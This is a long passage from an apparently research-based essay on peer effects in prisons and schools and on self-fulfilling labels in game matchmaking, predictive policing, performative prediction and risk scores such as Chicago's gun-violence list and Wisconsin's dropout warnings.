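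For people with a burglary record, a typical increase in the share of burglars around them, 16 percentage points, raised the chance of a new burglary charge within a year from 13.6 to 16.6 percent (β = 0.19). For felony drug offenses, the chance rose from 28.5 to 31.6 percent. The researchers found such effects for six of the ten types of crime they examined. Among people with no record of the crime in question, the effect was close to zero in every category, so this exposure seems to have encouraged people to repeat crimes but not to take up new ones.

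In the model from the Call of Duty research, separating offenders changes the total amount of bad conduct only if some people are more susceptible to bad company than others, as some were in Florida. Suppose two facilities hold 100 young people each, and 80 of the 200 have a burglary record. If they are mixed evenly, 40 percent of the people in each facility have a burglary record. Putting all 80 in one facility doubles that share for them, which raises each one's chance of a new burglary charge by 0.19 × 0.4, or 7.6 percentage points, so about six more of them would be charged. The other 120 don't benefit, because burglars had no effect on them. Six is a rough guide at best, because the calculation applies the 0.19 estimate to a change much larger than the ordinary variation it came from.

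Danish research found a similar pattern with weaker effects. Damm and Gorinas (2020), in *Prison as a Criminal School*, used registers covering the whole Danish prison population and again found that prisoners did not pick up new kinds of crime. Fellow prisoners strengthened existing habits in crimes that take skill, planning or contacts (drug crime, theft, burglary and selling stolen goods) and in crimes that people often commit in groups (threats and vandalism). An earlier working paper, Damm and Gorinas (2016), studied first-time prisoners aged 18 to 21 and estimated the effect of a typical change in fellow prisoners at only 1 to 2 percent.

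The Danish results for violence are less stable. The working paper reported that similar peers had no effect on violent and sexual offenses, with a hint that they encouraged robbery. In the published version, prisoners who served time with others of the same specialty were less likely to repeat violent offenses, a category that included robbery and sexual offenses. If the later result holds, grouping violent people together would reduce their violence, and offenders do not always make each other worse. Because the finding changed between drafts, it needs a second study before prisons base their design on it.

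In a preliminary paper, Johnsen and Khoury studied 154,441 prison stays in Norway that began between 2000 and 2010. Prisoners whose peers typically had arrest records one standard deviation longer collected 6 percent more charges over the next five years. Johnsen and Khoury also compared pairs of prisoners who overlapped in a prison with pairs who entered the same prison a few months apart and never met. Overlapping made a pair 38 percent more likely to be involved in a crime together later.

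One study's findings differ from those of the Florida and Danish studies on what passes between prisoners. The influence was stronger between people of similar age and origin but weaker between people imprisoned for the same type of crime, which suggests that prisoners gain criminal partners more than criminal skills. Another Florida study, attributed to Stevenson, partly supports this. Peers' criminal experience mattered for young people who went home near one another and could presumably stay in touch. Among those who went home to places far apart, only traits such as aggression seemed to spread.

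### Grouping by attainment in schools

Grouping similar people can also help them, including those at the bottom. *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2011) reports an experiment in 121 Kenyan primary schools that each had a single first-grade class. Each school received funding for an extra teacher and split its class in two, by earlier attainment in 61 schools and at random in the other 60. After 18 months, pupils in the schools that grouped by attainment scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Pupils in both the lower and upper halves gained.

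In the Kenyan schools with random classes, pupils who happened to get stronger classmates learned more. Sorting pupils into weaker and stronger classes should therefore have hurt those in the weaker ones. The researchers think that teachers with a narrower range of pupils could teach at their level, and that this made up for the loss of stronger classmates. To check, they compared pupils just below the middle, who went into the weaker class, with pupils just above it, who went into the stronger one. The two groups ended up with similar scores, despite having very different classmates.

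Peer effects among college roommates look more like those among the Florida burglars. Bayer and colleagues cite research by Kremer and Levy, who found that men had grades a quarter of a point lower on average if their randomly assigned roommates had drunk alcohol before college. The drop was a full point for men who had been frequent drinkers themselves.

Estimates of how people affect one another may not be enough to design groups that help them. In *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013) used years of records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigned new students to squadrons at random, to estimate how students of different ability affected one another. They then wrote an algorithm to build squadrons intended to help the weakest students most. The Academy placed half of the incoming students this way and half at random. The weakest students in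 the designed squadrons did worse than similar students in the random ones.

The researchers found out why by looking at friendships. In the designed squadrons, weak students avoided the strong students meant to help them and formed groups among themselves. The earlier records came from squadrons where the mix of students varied slightly by chance, and they did not predict how students would behave when the mix changed a lot. The same objection applies to the burglary calculation above, and to any company trying to work out the ideal lobby from data on ordinary ones.

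### Peers, conditions and stigma

A harsher placement changes several things at once, including prison conditions and the people a prisoner lives with, and the right response depends on which of them causes the extra crime. Chen and Shapiro point out that if conditions cause it, moving everyone to a stricter prison would raise total crime. If other prisoners cause it, moving one person up a level harms that person but gives the people already there better company, so total crime stays roughly the same.

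Conditions changed at the federal cutoff. In a 1991 survey, 14 percent of minimum-security prisoners had received a furlough, a temporary release, during their stay, compared with 2.5 percent in low security. Assaults on other prisoners involved 3.3 percent of prisoners in low security and 1.1 percent in minimum security. But low-security prisons also held more people with violent records, so the cutoff can't separate the effect of conditions from the effect of peers. The Florida and Danish studies come closer because they compare prisoners in the same facility who had different peers, so their peer findings don't depend on one facility being harsher than another.

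Caceres Bravo gives the clearest comparison of the possible causes. He estimated how much each of 26 Pennsylvania prisons changed the conduct of the men sent there from 2010 to 2020 by comparing men with similar records who arrived in the same month. He tested these estimates on men who transferred between prisons, and their misconduct changed by about as much as predicted. The worst tenth of prisons roughly doubled a man's minor misconduct compared with the best tenth. They also raised his chance of returning to prison for a new crime within five years by 0.9 percentage points, or 11 percent.

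Overcrowding and a prison's mix of offenders predicted which prisons were bad, but security level did not. This fits the view that a stricter regime isn't harmful in itself, though prisons differ in many ways and 26 is a small sample. The results also suggest a remedy other than mixing everyone together. Caceres Bravo calculates that sending a fifth of new prisoners to the best prisons, which had spare room after the COVID-19 pandemic, would cut those men's misconduct by up to 40 percent. This assumes that the good prisons would stay good when more people arrived.

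The evidence on stigma is the weakest. Chen and Shapiro's medical prisoners were scored like everyone else but not placed in prisons according to their scores, and a higher score alone did not raise their rearrests. In Kenya, pupils placed in the lower-achieving class knew roughly how they ranked and still gained. Neither case tests a label that other people see and act on for years, such as a criminal record that employers can check. Labels can also lead to closer monitoring, which increases recorded misconduct even if behavior does not change.

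### What carries over to a half-hour lobby

Prisoners spend far longer together than players do. The median overlap between two Norwegian prisoners was 20 days, as long as 960 half-hour matches. In the 2002 draft, Chen and Shapiro estimated that each additional year served roughly doubled the effect of higher security, although the estimate was imprecise. The voice-chat research found that one unpleasant lobby can still change how someone behaves immediately, but strangers who part after 30 minutes have little chance to build the partnerships that Johnsen and Khoury saw.

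A closed pool is more like a prison than a single lobby is, because its members can meet repeatedly. If a pool has only enough players for one ten-player match, each player meets the same nine people all evening, and possibly for weeks. Players matched on a sliding scale in a large game, such as ARC Raiders, meet people with similar habits but rarely the same people twice. If lasting contact causes the harm, a small quarantine pool should be riskier than a sliding scale, and the risk should grow as the company makes the pool more selective.

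The Danish and Florida results suggest that the type of offense matters too. Cheating resembles the crimes that prisoners reinforced in each other, because it takes equipment and know-how, and cheaters who are grouped together can easily share suppliers. Insults after a bad loss are more like spontaneous violence, for which the Danish evidence showed no reinforcement and perhaps the reverse. The analogy is limited because most cheaters can already find one another on forums, and game players are a much broader group than young people in custody.

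In Kenya, grouping helped the weaker pupils because someone changed what they were taught, so it is a poor precedent for a prisoner's island that has nothing like a teacher. Norway may offer a similar lesson. Johnsen and Khoury cite research in which imprisonment there reduced reoffending among people who would otherwise have received a fine or community work. Every prisoner in that system has to work, study or take part in a program, and being held with other offenders did not cancel the benefit. A separate queue that only changes a player's opponents groups similar people together without such a program.

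Game companies could use this research's methods more safely than its results. Many already use thresholds, so they could compare players just above and just below one. This would be awkward in Dota 2 because players can see their behavior scores. Someone at 2,990 who wants voice chat back at 3,000 can play a few careful matches, so players just above the threshold would be more motivated than those just below it. Federal prisoners could not raise their scores this way. A hidden score such as Counter-Strike's Trust Factor would give a cleaner comparison.

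## How can a label make itself true?

A placement can change someone's record without changing anything about the person. Suppose a player in an online shooter never starts a fight but always shoots back. Other players attack him in 60 percent of rounds in hostile lobbies and 10 percent in calm ones. The software sends anyone who exchanges fire in at least 40 percent of rounds to hostile lobbies, no matter who shot first. If his first lobby is hostile, he scores 60 percent and stays in hostile lobbies, but if it is calm, he scores 10 percent and stays in calm ones.

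The score seems accurate in both cases because it correctly predicts how often he will exchange fire next week. But it doesn't distinguish him from someone who attacks people in 60 percent of rounds wherever he plays. If the software counted only the fights a player starts, the peaceful player would score 0 percent in both kinds of lobby, and the aggressive one would still score 60.

### What ARC Raiders counted

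ARC Raiders, which tends to match players with others of similar playstyle, did not make this distinction until May 2026, and Embark Studios acknowledged that cautious players could have looked more aggressive than they were. Until the same update, the game also gave too much weight to rounds that a player surrendered immediately. Those rounds can have a similar flaw, because if someone gives up whenever a lobby looks dangerous, that player's record partly reflects the lobbies.

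Embark explained in its July patch notes, reprinted in *Live Update 1.39.0* (DannehTV, 2026), that self-defense had still counted after the May correction, though much less than starting a fight. If self-defense counted a quarter as much, the player in the example would score 15 percent in hostile lobbies and 2.5 percent in calm ones. Both scores are below the 40 percent threshold, so it would no longer trap him. But ARC Raiders uses a sliding scale, so even that smaller difference would affect whom he meets.

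On July 28, Embark began testing a version in which self-defense does not count at all. GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders makes it official* described the test as a trial with a player survey. A squad now counts as defending if another squad damages, downs or knocks out one of its members first. Long, damaging fights count for more than stray hits, and joining a fight between two other squads counts as starting one.

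Under these rules, a hostile lobby can still raise a peaceful player's score. If an attacker shoots and misses, and the player shoots back and hits, the player seems to have struck first. A player who steps in to rescue a stranger also counts as starting a fight. Both situations are probably more common where people shoot on sight.

A label can also carry over from one setting to another. With *Live Update 1.36.0*, Embark began tracking playstyle separately for rounds played alone, in pairs and in threes. Until then, a player who was friendly when alone could pull two squadmates who loved fighting into more cooperative lobbies.

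Embark could avoid much of the problem by asking players what they want. Other people's attacks cannot directly change what a player picks from a menu, though a bad week may influence the choice. Schroth put the share of players who would rather avoid one another at 37 percent when Embark announced its trial of optional matches without fighting between players. Connolly (2026) reported in *ARC Raiders Concludes PvE Test Run and Confirms Next Steps* that the trial had ended by October 20.

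### Changed conduct, closer watching and missing outcomes

In the two-lobby example, placing the player in hostile lobbies makes him exchange fire more often. Something similar happened in Florida's juvenile facilities, where young people with a burglary record were more likely to face new burglary charges if they had lived among more burglars.

A label can also seem right because someone watches the labeled person more closely. Suppose two players each insult someone in 10 percent of their matches. A company has flagged one of them, so it reviews 50 of that player's matches and only five of the other's. It will find about five offenses by the flagged player and probably one or none by the other. The flagged player's longer record then seems to justify the flag, although both players insult people at the same rate.

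In other cases, the evidence that might prove a label wrong never appears. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and bail is the standard example. A judge finds out whether a defendant comes back to court only if the judge releases that person before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes such decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk scores are supposed to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes the same difficulty in child welfare, where the agency sees some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in cases it chose to investigate.

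According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such records estimates how often an outcome occurs only among the people whom a decision-maker had already selected. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge sees in court that 50 of them have family support, which the files omit, and releases only those 50. Five of them miss their trial, so the model gives anyone with that file a 10 percent risk. If 40 percent of the other 50 would have missed trial if released, the real rate for the whole group is 25 percent.

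In that example, the missing outcomes make the detained people look safer than they are. They can also hide a judge's mistake. If a judge wrongly believes that people from one neighborhood always run away and never releases them, no defendant from there can prove the judge wrong. Similarly, a company that permanently bans a player can't see whether that player would have behaved better.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) dealt with selective labels when comparing a Wisconsin judge's decisions with the recommendations of a risk assessment called the PSA. Where they disagreed, the PSA tended to be harsher. The records show what people did after the judge released them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, but not what people who had to deposit cash would have done on a signature bond. This makes it easier to check whether the PSA was too harsh than whether the judge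 was.

### The Oakland simulation

Police forecasting software is the best-studied case of a system that may create its own evidence. The American company PredPol based its algorithm on a model of earthquake aftershocks. A recorded crime raises the predicted crime rate for the surrounding area, and this effect fades over time. Police send extra patrols to the places with the highest predicted rates.

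*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate that did not come from the police. It combined a synthetic population of the city with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each square of a map used illegal drugs. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

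The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. The algorithm forecast drug crime in every square for each day of 2011, and the researchers counted how often each square would have qualified for extra patrols. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

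Up to this point, the simulated patrols had no effect on the crime records. To add a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they fed the extra crimes into the next forecasts. This made the gap between the forecasts for targeted squares and those for other squares wider than it was without the extra crimes.

The simulation shows only what could happen, because it used no predictions from real deployments, as The Markup (2021) pointed out. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the simulation used drug crime because a health survey offered something to compare with the police data. She added that the loop would make the police records unrepresentative even if they had been representative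 at the start.

PredPol's founders later studied real patrols in Los Angeles and reported that the overall arrest rate for people of color was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have the same bias if they relied on the same records. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the Los Angeles research did not examine where patrols became concentrated after long use of the software.

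### How a one-point difference can draw every patrol

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the loop with a mathematical model. A police officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for crimes on record in A and black balls for crimes on record in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of the same color goes into the urn.

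Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run mix is random rather than reliably half and half, with odds that depend on the balls it started with. If it starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely. A department could therefore end up sending 80 percent of its patrols to one of two areas with equal crime rates because of a few early finds.

If crime rates differ even slightly between two areas, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of areas where a visit finds crime 10 percent and 11 percent of the time. A fair division would send the second area only about 52 percent of patrols, but it eventually gets all of them.

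A simpler version, in which a department divides its patrols each month in proportion to the previous month's finds, shows why. Patrols start out equal, and each patrol in B records 1.1 times as much crime as one in A. The next month B therefore gets 1.1 times as many patrols, and its recorded crime rises to 1.21 times A's. B receives 76 percent of patrols after twelve months and 91 percent after 24. The urn also shifts patrols toward B, but more slowly because it keeps the old balls.

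The researchers repeated the exercise with figures from Oakland. The area with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 balls in the urn, and the next one with 379. Estimated daily drug use was 3.69 incidents in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. In simulations of 1,000 days, its share moved toward 100 percent.

Residents' crime reports provide a partial check because they can come from areas without patrols. When these reports and police discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the first Oakland area at about 60 percent, fairly close to the correct 56.7 percent. But this assumes that residents of every area report the same share of crimes. Semsar and colleagues cite a simulation based on Bogotá in which a forecasting system predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes.

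### Correcting for where police looked

Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some of the discovered crimes. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other area's color. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, this rule discards about 90 percent of the crimes found in A and 10 percent of those found in B.

In 1,000 days with that split, an officer who finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B would find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. After the correction, about 9 remain in A and 9.9 in B, the correct ratio of 10 to 11. A department could instead keep every record and give it less weight the more often police visit the area, as statisticians do when a survey samples some groups more heavily. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction, because patrols did not find them.

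The correction also worked when the researchers applied it to PredPol's data without changing the algorithm. In 300 one-year simulations of each scenario, the ordinary system's patrol shares swung widely between runs and did not settle at the correct level. The corrected system's shares varied around that level, though the forecasts remained noisy.

The method may work less well outside the simulation because it assumes that officers who visit an area find crime in proportion to how much there is. It cannot correct for officers who search some residents more than others. It also needs every area to have some chance of a visit. If police patrol only the ten highest-ranked places, the other places have no discovered crimes to reweight.

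In 2026, Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols under PredPol and under ordinary hot-spot policing, which maps where past crimes cluster. They ran the simulation with eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting by residents. Each simulated officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighborhood, and the detected crimes helped determine the next day's patrols.

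Both approaches developed feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight combinations, and in five it had the smallest average difference in police share between Black and white neighborhoods. But the researchers concluded that it amplified bias faster than hot-spot policing and might do worse over a longer period. In some cases, the loop pushed patrols toward white neighborhoods, unlike in Oakland. The simulation treated the city's crime records as the true pattern of crime, so it could not show how either method handles crimes that police never hear about.

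### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies often respond to changing behavior by retraining their models on new data, and the paper works out when this helps if the model itself is causing the change.

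A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. If D(θ) is the data that appear when model θ is in use, and the loss measures prediction error, then

θ_stable = the θ that minimizes average loss on D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model produces the same model. In the two-lobby example, a prediction of 60 percent is stable because it sends the player to hostile lobbies, where he exchanges fire 60 percent of the time. A prediction of 10 percent is also stable, because it sends him to the other lobbies, where he exchanges fire 10 percent of the time.

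Suppose instead that the lobbies change gradually with the score, so that the percentage of rounds in which a player exchanges fire is 10 plus half his current score. If he starts with a score of 90 percent, he exchanges fire in 55 percent of rounds, so retraining sets his score to 55. His score then falls to 37.5 and about 29 before settling at 20. If he starts at zero, it rises through 10, 15 and 17.5 and also settles at 20. The starting label no longer affects his score, but the score is still twice the 10 percent of rounds in which he would exchange fire if the software rated him as harmless.

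Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining always reaches a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss rises away from its best point, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change. In the gradual example, ε is 0.5 and γ / β is 1, so the scores converge. With a threshold, a one-point change in the score can raise the rate from 10 to 60 percent. No finite ε covers such a jump, so the guarantee fails and the starting label can decide the result.

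Retraining may also never settle. In one of their examples, a prediction of at least one half makes the outcome 0, and a lower prediction makes it 1. Something like this would happen if patrols deterred all crime. Police would go where the forecast was high and find no crime, the next forecast would be low, police would leave, and crime would return. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the required conditions fails.

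*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that the only stable model can be the worst one available, even when retraining reliably leads to it. In an invented example, a company chooses how much to trust players it once flagged, from 0 to 1. Trust at level t causes t² / 2 in extra abuse and brings a benefit of t times the players' good conduct. That conduct rises to 0.75t as the players respond to being trusted.

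If the company starts with a trust level of 0.5, it observes good conduct of 0.375. The best trust level for that conduct is also 0.375, so the company lowers its trust. The players respond with worse conduct, and the company lowers its trust again, until trust reaches zero. Players then show no good conduct, and the data seem to justify the policy. But full trust would have been better than any other choice, with a benefit of 0.75 and a cost of 0.5.

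Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models are close to the best ones if the loss is well behaved, and that the gap shrinks as people respond less to the model. Retraining is therefore less risky for a company whose matches barely affect how people play.

Even the most accurate model may be bad for the people it sorts. Suppose one group has a 60 percent chance of some outcome without any feedback and another has 40 percent, and predictions pull the real chances further apart. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues with a moderate pull, the stable model predicts 62.5 and 37.5 percent. The model with the lowest error predicts about 67 and 33 percent. By exaggerating the difference, it pushes the groups further apart and makes their behavior easier to predict.

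### What sociologists said about labels

Sociologists described such loops long before anyone trained a model. Robert Merton popularized the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using the example of a bank that fails because its depositors believe it will. In *Social Pathology* (1951), Edwin Lemert distinguished primary deviance, a person's original rule-breaking, from secondary deviance, which develops as the person adapts to how others react. In *Outsiders* (1963), Howard Becker argued that acts and people are deviant because society labels them so, and that the label can shape what a person does next. This approach became known as labeling theory.

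Labeling theory covers two of the loops that software can create. Police who search one neighborhood more than another record more offenders there, even if residents of both behave the same. People whom employers and neighbors treat as criminals may lose the jobs and friends that would have helped them stop. In Lemert's account, the person also adjusts to other people's reactions and may come to see himself as an offender. A hidden matchmaking score can produce a loop without either change, since the player in the two-lobby example need not know that the score exists.

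The difference affects how easily the harm can be undone. If that player's habits haven't changed, his rate of exchanging fire falls to 10 percent as soon as the software moves him to calm lobbies. But if months in hostile lobbies have taught him to shoot first, or he now thinks of himself as a killer, he may go on attacking people after the move. A better count is enough in the first case, but in the second his habits have to change, and a corrected score will not change them by itself.

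### Does forgetting help?

One remedy is to let old data expire, but it is hard to decide how much to discard. Suppose the software in the two-lobby example reviews the player after each block of rounds, using only the data from that block and keeping the 40 percent threshold. The table shows the chance that luck moves him to the other lobby at any one review.

| Rounds in each block | Chance of moving from hostile to calm lobbies | Chance of moving from calm to hostile lobbies |
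|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| 100 | about 0.002% | practically zero |

With blocks of five rounds, he leaves hostile lobbies after about 57 rounds on average, but he returns so easily that he spends nearly half his time there. With blocks of 20, he rarely returns, but he takes about 950 rounds on average to leave. With blocks of 100, he almost certainly stays where he started. Forgetting helps him escape a bad label only by making the score less reliable, because the software is still counting the wrong thing.

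Discarding past data does not solve the policing problem either. Ensign and colleagues gave every ball in their urn model a 1 percent chance of disappearing after each round, and the patrols still moved toward a single area. In Baltimore, the racial gap in police share changed fastest under hot-spot policing with a one-month memory in five of eight combinations. With a one-year memory, the gap usually changed more slowly, but its average was the largest of the three methods in six of the eight.

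Mathematical work also suggests that including some older data in retraining can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) found that training on data from the last two rounds, instead of only the latest, guarantees convergence in more cases. With more than five rounds, the paper's guarantee covers fewer cases than training on the latest round alone. These results concern only whether retraining settles on a stable model, which could still be a bad one.

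### Looking where the system would not

Random placement addresses the problem more directly, because it produces evidence that does not depend on the label. In the urn model, an officer who visits areas at random will eventually learn their true crime rates. A game could move the player from hostile lobbies to a calm one every tenth round. After 100 rounds, he would have exchanged fire in about 54 of 90 hostile rounds and one of ten calm rounds. That would be a strong sign that the lobbies explain most of his score.

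Courts can sometimes get similar evidence without randomizing anyone. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research that uses the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, nine of whom miss their trial, and a lenient judge releases 80, of whom 16 do. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then seven of the 20 additional people missed their trial, a rate of 35 percent. This is a direct estimate for people the strict judge would have kept in jail, but it doesn't cover the 20 whom neither judge releases.

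Another approach fills in missing outcomes by assuming that experts are right when they consistently reject a case. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed this for decisions such as whether to investigate a report about a child. It is reasonable when the experts know something that is missing from the data, but if they share a prejudice, it would make that prejudice look like fact.

Correcting for how closely someone was watched is easier, because it uses records the company already has. In the earlier example, a company that divided the number of offenses by the number of matches it reviewed would estimate a rate of about 10 percent for both players, though five matches are too few for a reliable estimate. The correction would not help the player in the two-lobby example, because the software monitors every round he plays and he really does exchange fire in 60 percent of the hostile ones. To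 treat him fairly, the company would have to compare him with other players in the same lobbies or count only the fights he starts.

A scheduled review can stop a label from lasting forever by default. But if the reviewer looks at the same record, the player will score 60 percent again and stay where he is. The review would work better with a trial in calm lobbies. If he played ten rounds there and returned to the hostile lobbies only after exchanging fire in four or more, he would pass almost 99 percent of the time, while someone who attacks people in 60 percent of rounds wherever he plays would pass about 5 percent of the time. The drawback is that players in calm lobbies would have to put up with the real attackers for ten rounds at each review.

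## Do risk scores achieve their aims in policing, schools, welfare and transport?

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to cause or suffer a specified harm. Public agencies often use these scores to try to prevent the harm they predict. A school that predicts a pupil will drop out, for example, wants to step in so that the pupil graduates. A score can therefore predict a harm without helping the agency prevent it, because acting on the score may not reduce the harm.

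Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils and enough tutors for 100 of them. Software sorts the pupils by their risk of dropping out.

| Risk group | Pupils | Drop out without tutoring | Drop out with tutoring | Dropouts prevented by tutoring 100 pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Middle | 100 | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Low | 800 | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The score predicts dropout very well, since high-risk pupils are 30 times as likely to drop out as low-risk ones. But the school prevents three times as many dropouts by tutoring the middle group as by tutoring the high-risk group, perhaps because high-risk pupils have troubles at home that tutoring can't fix. If tutoring helped nobody, the score would be just as accurate, but using it to assign tutoring would prevent no dropouts.

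Effective help also makes a risk score harder to check. If tutoring kept all 100 pupils rated high-risk from dropping out, all 100 ratings would look like false alarms. An evaluator needs to know what happens to similar people who get no help.

### Chicago's list

In March 2013, Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people they considered most at risk of gun violence. The model behind the list, built by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, measured people's social ties to homicide victims. It counted the victims a person had been arrested with and those one step further away in the network of shared arrests, giving more weight to recent arrests.

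Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Over the following year, 0.7 percent of the people on the list died by homicide, more than 200 times the rate among residents with no criminal record. That is a strong prediction in relative terms, but those deaths were only three of Chicago's 405 homicides that year. Even if police had protected everyone on the list, they would have prevented less than 1 percent of the killings.

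The police risk scores don't seem to have protected anyone. Police had adjusted the list by hand, leaving out some people with high scores, which let researchers compare people on the list with others who had similar scores, ages and arrest records. Both groups were about equally likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list was introduced, but the researchers found a similar fall when they repeated the analysis as if the list had started several months earlier.

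The only clear difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this rests on only nine arrests, compared with five in the matched group. The department explained that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, officers were using the list to solve crimes, although it was meant to identify people in danger.

Commanders had little idea what else to do with the list. Headquarters told them to tailor their own response, and the list went unmentioned in more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at the department's management meetings. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on it, and only one of the 22 sent a commander and a nonprofit worker to warn them and connect them with help. Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether the idea was wrong or the police had barely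 tried it.

Later versions predicted better. The developers reported that 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by a newer version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. But according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND published its findings on version 1, the department said it was already using version 5.

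By July 2018, nearly 400,000 people had scores. Anyone arrested in the four years before the calculation got a score, even if a court later acquitted them, but gunshot victims with no arrests did not. The scores then stayed the same for almost two and a half years. One district commander guessed that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed only 16 percent as gang members. People whom police had visited because of their scores could face harsher charges if they were later arrested. The department ended the program on November 1, 2019.

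Another Chicago program, READI, paired prediction with much more substantial support, including an 18-month job and cognitive behavioral therapy. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, by Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of READI with 2,456 people, some identified by an algorithm and others through human referrals. Both routes found men in great danger, and the control group suffered 11 shootings or killings per 100 men over 20 months. The program did not significantly change the trial's main measure of serious violence over that period, though the men referred by outreach workers did show large improvements.

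### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system estimated each middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 factors such as test scores, absences, suspensions, family income and race. Schools saw a score from 0 to 100 and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked predictions of on-time graduation for about 215,000 pupils. Given one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not, the score would rank them correctly 80 percent of the time. About 97 percent of pupils labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent at moderate risk and just under 70 percent at high risk. Most high-risk pupils therefore graduated on time, although some may have done so because a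 school helped them.

To test whether the label led to useful help, the researchers compared pupils on either side of the cutoff, much as Chen and Shapiro had done with federal prisoners. The state called pupils high risk if their score plus a margin of error, usually about three points, was below 78.5. A pupil who scored 75.4 would typically be labeled high risk and a pupil who scored 75.6 moderate risk, though their prospects were almost the same. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise.

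Five more graduates for every 100 pupils labeled would be a substantial benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. The comparison covers only pupils near the cutoff, so it would miss any benefit to pupils at much higher risk. It would also miss the effect of any help that schools gave to both groups.

Schools may not have known what to do with the warnings, which could explain a weak effect. The state recommended starting with high-risk pupils but, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes, it did not prescribe a response or systematically record what schools did. Trials of similar systems elsewhere have had modest results. In one trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grade averages did not change. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*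 (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failure.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that choosing pupils for extra help by the characteristics of their school and district would raise graduation rates at least as much as choosing them by individual score. Wisconsin's schools are so segregated by income and race that five of them account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Within a school, a pupil's test scores, race and gender add little to predictions of who will graduate.

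They assume that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. That assumption fails in the tutoring example above, where the middle group benefits most. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. But Perdomo told The Markup that warnings about whole schools would be "much more actionable", since a state can send a struggling school money or staff.

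The individual scores also ranked pupils unfairly, because they understated everyone's chances of graduating, but more so for white pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80 percent chance of graduating, white pupils scored around 35 and non-white pupils around 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore help white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally at risk.

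A lower place on the list produced by Wisconsin's dropout algorithm is a disadvantage only if being labeled a likely dropout brings help. Some former pupils thought the label brought stigma instead, which would make a lower place an advantage. Kennise Perry, who had attended schools in Milwaukee and Waukesha, said of the system in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them".

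Wisconsin withdrew its dropout risk scores on October 12, 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page still lists the system's future as under evaluation and directs schools to use local data.

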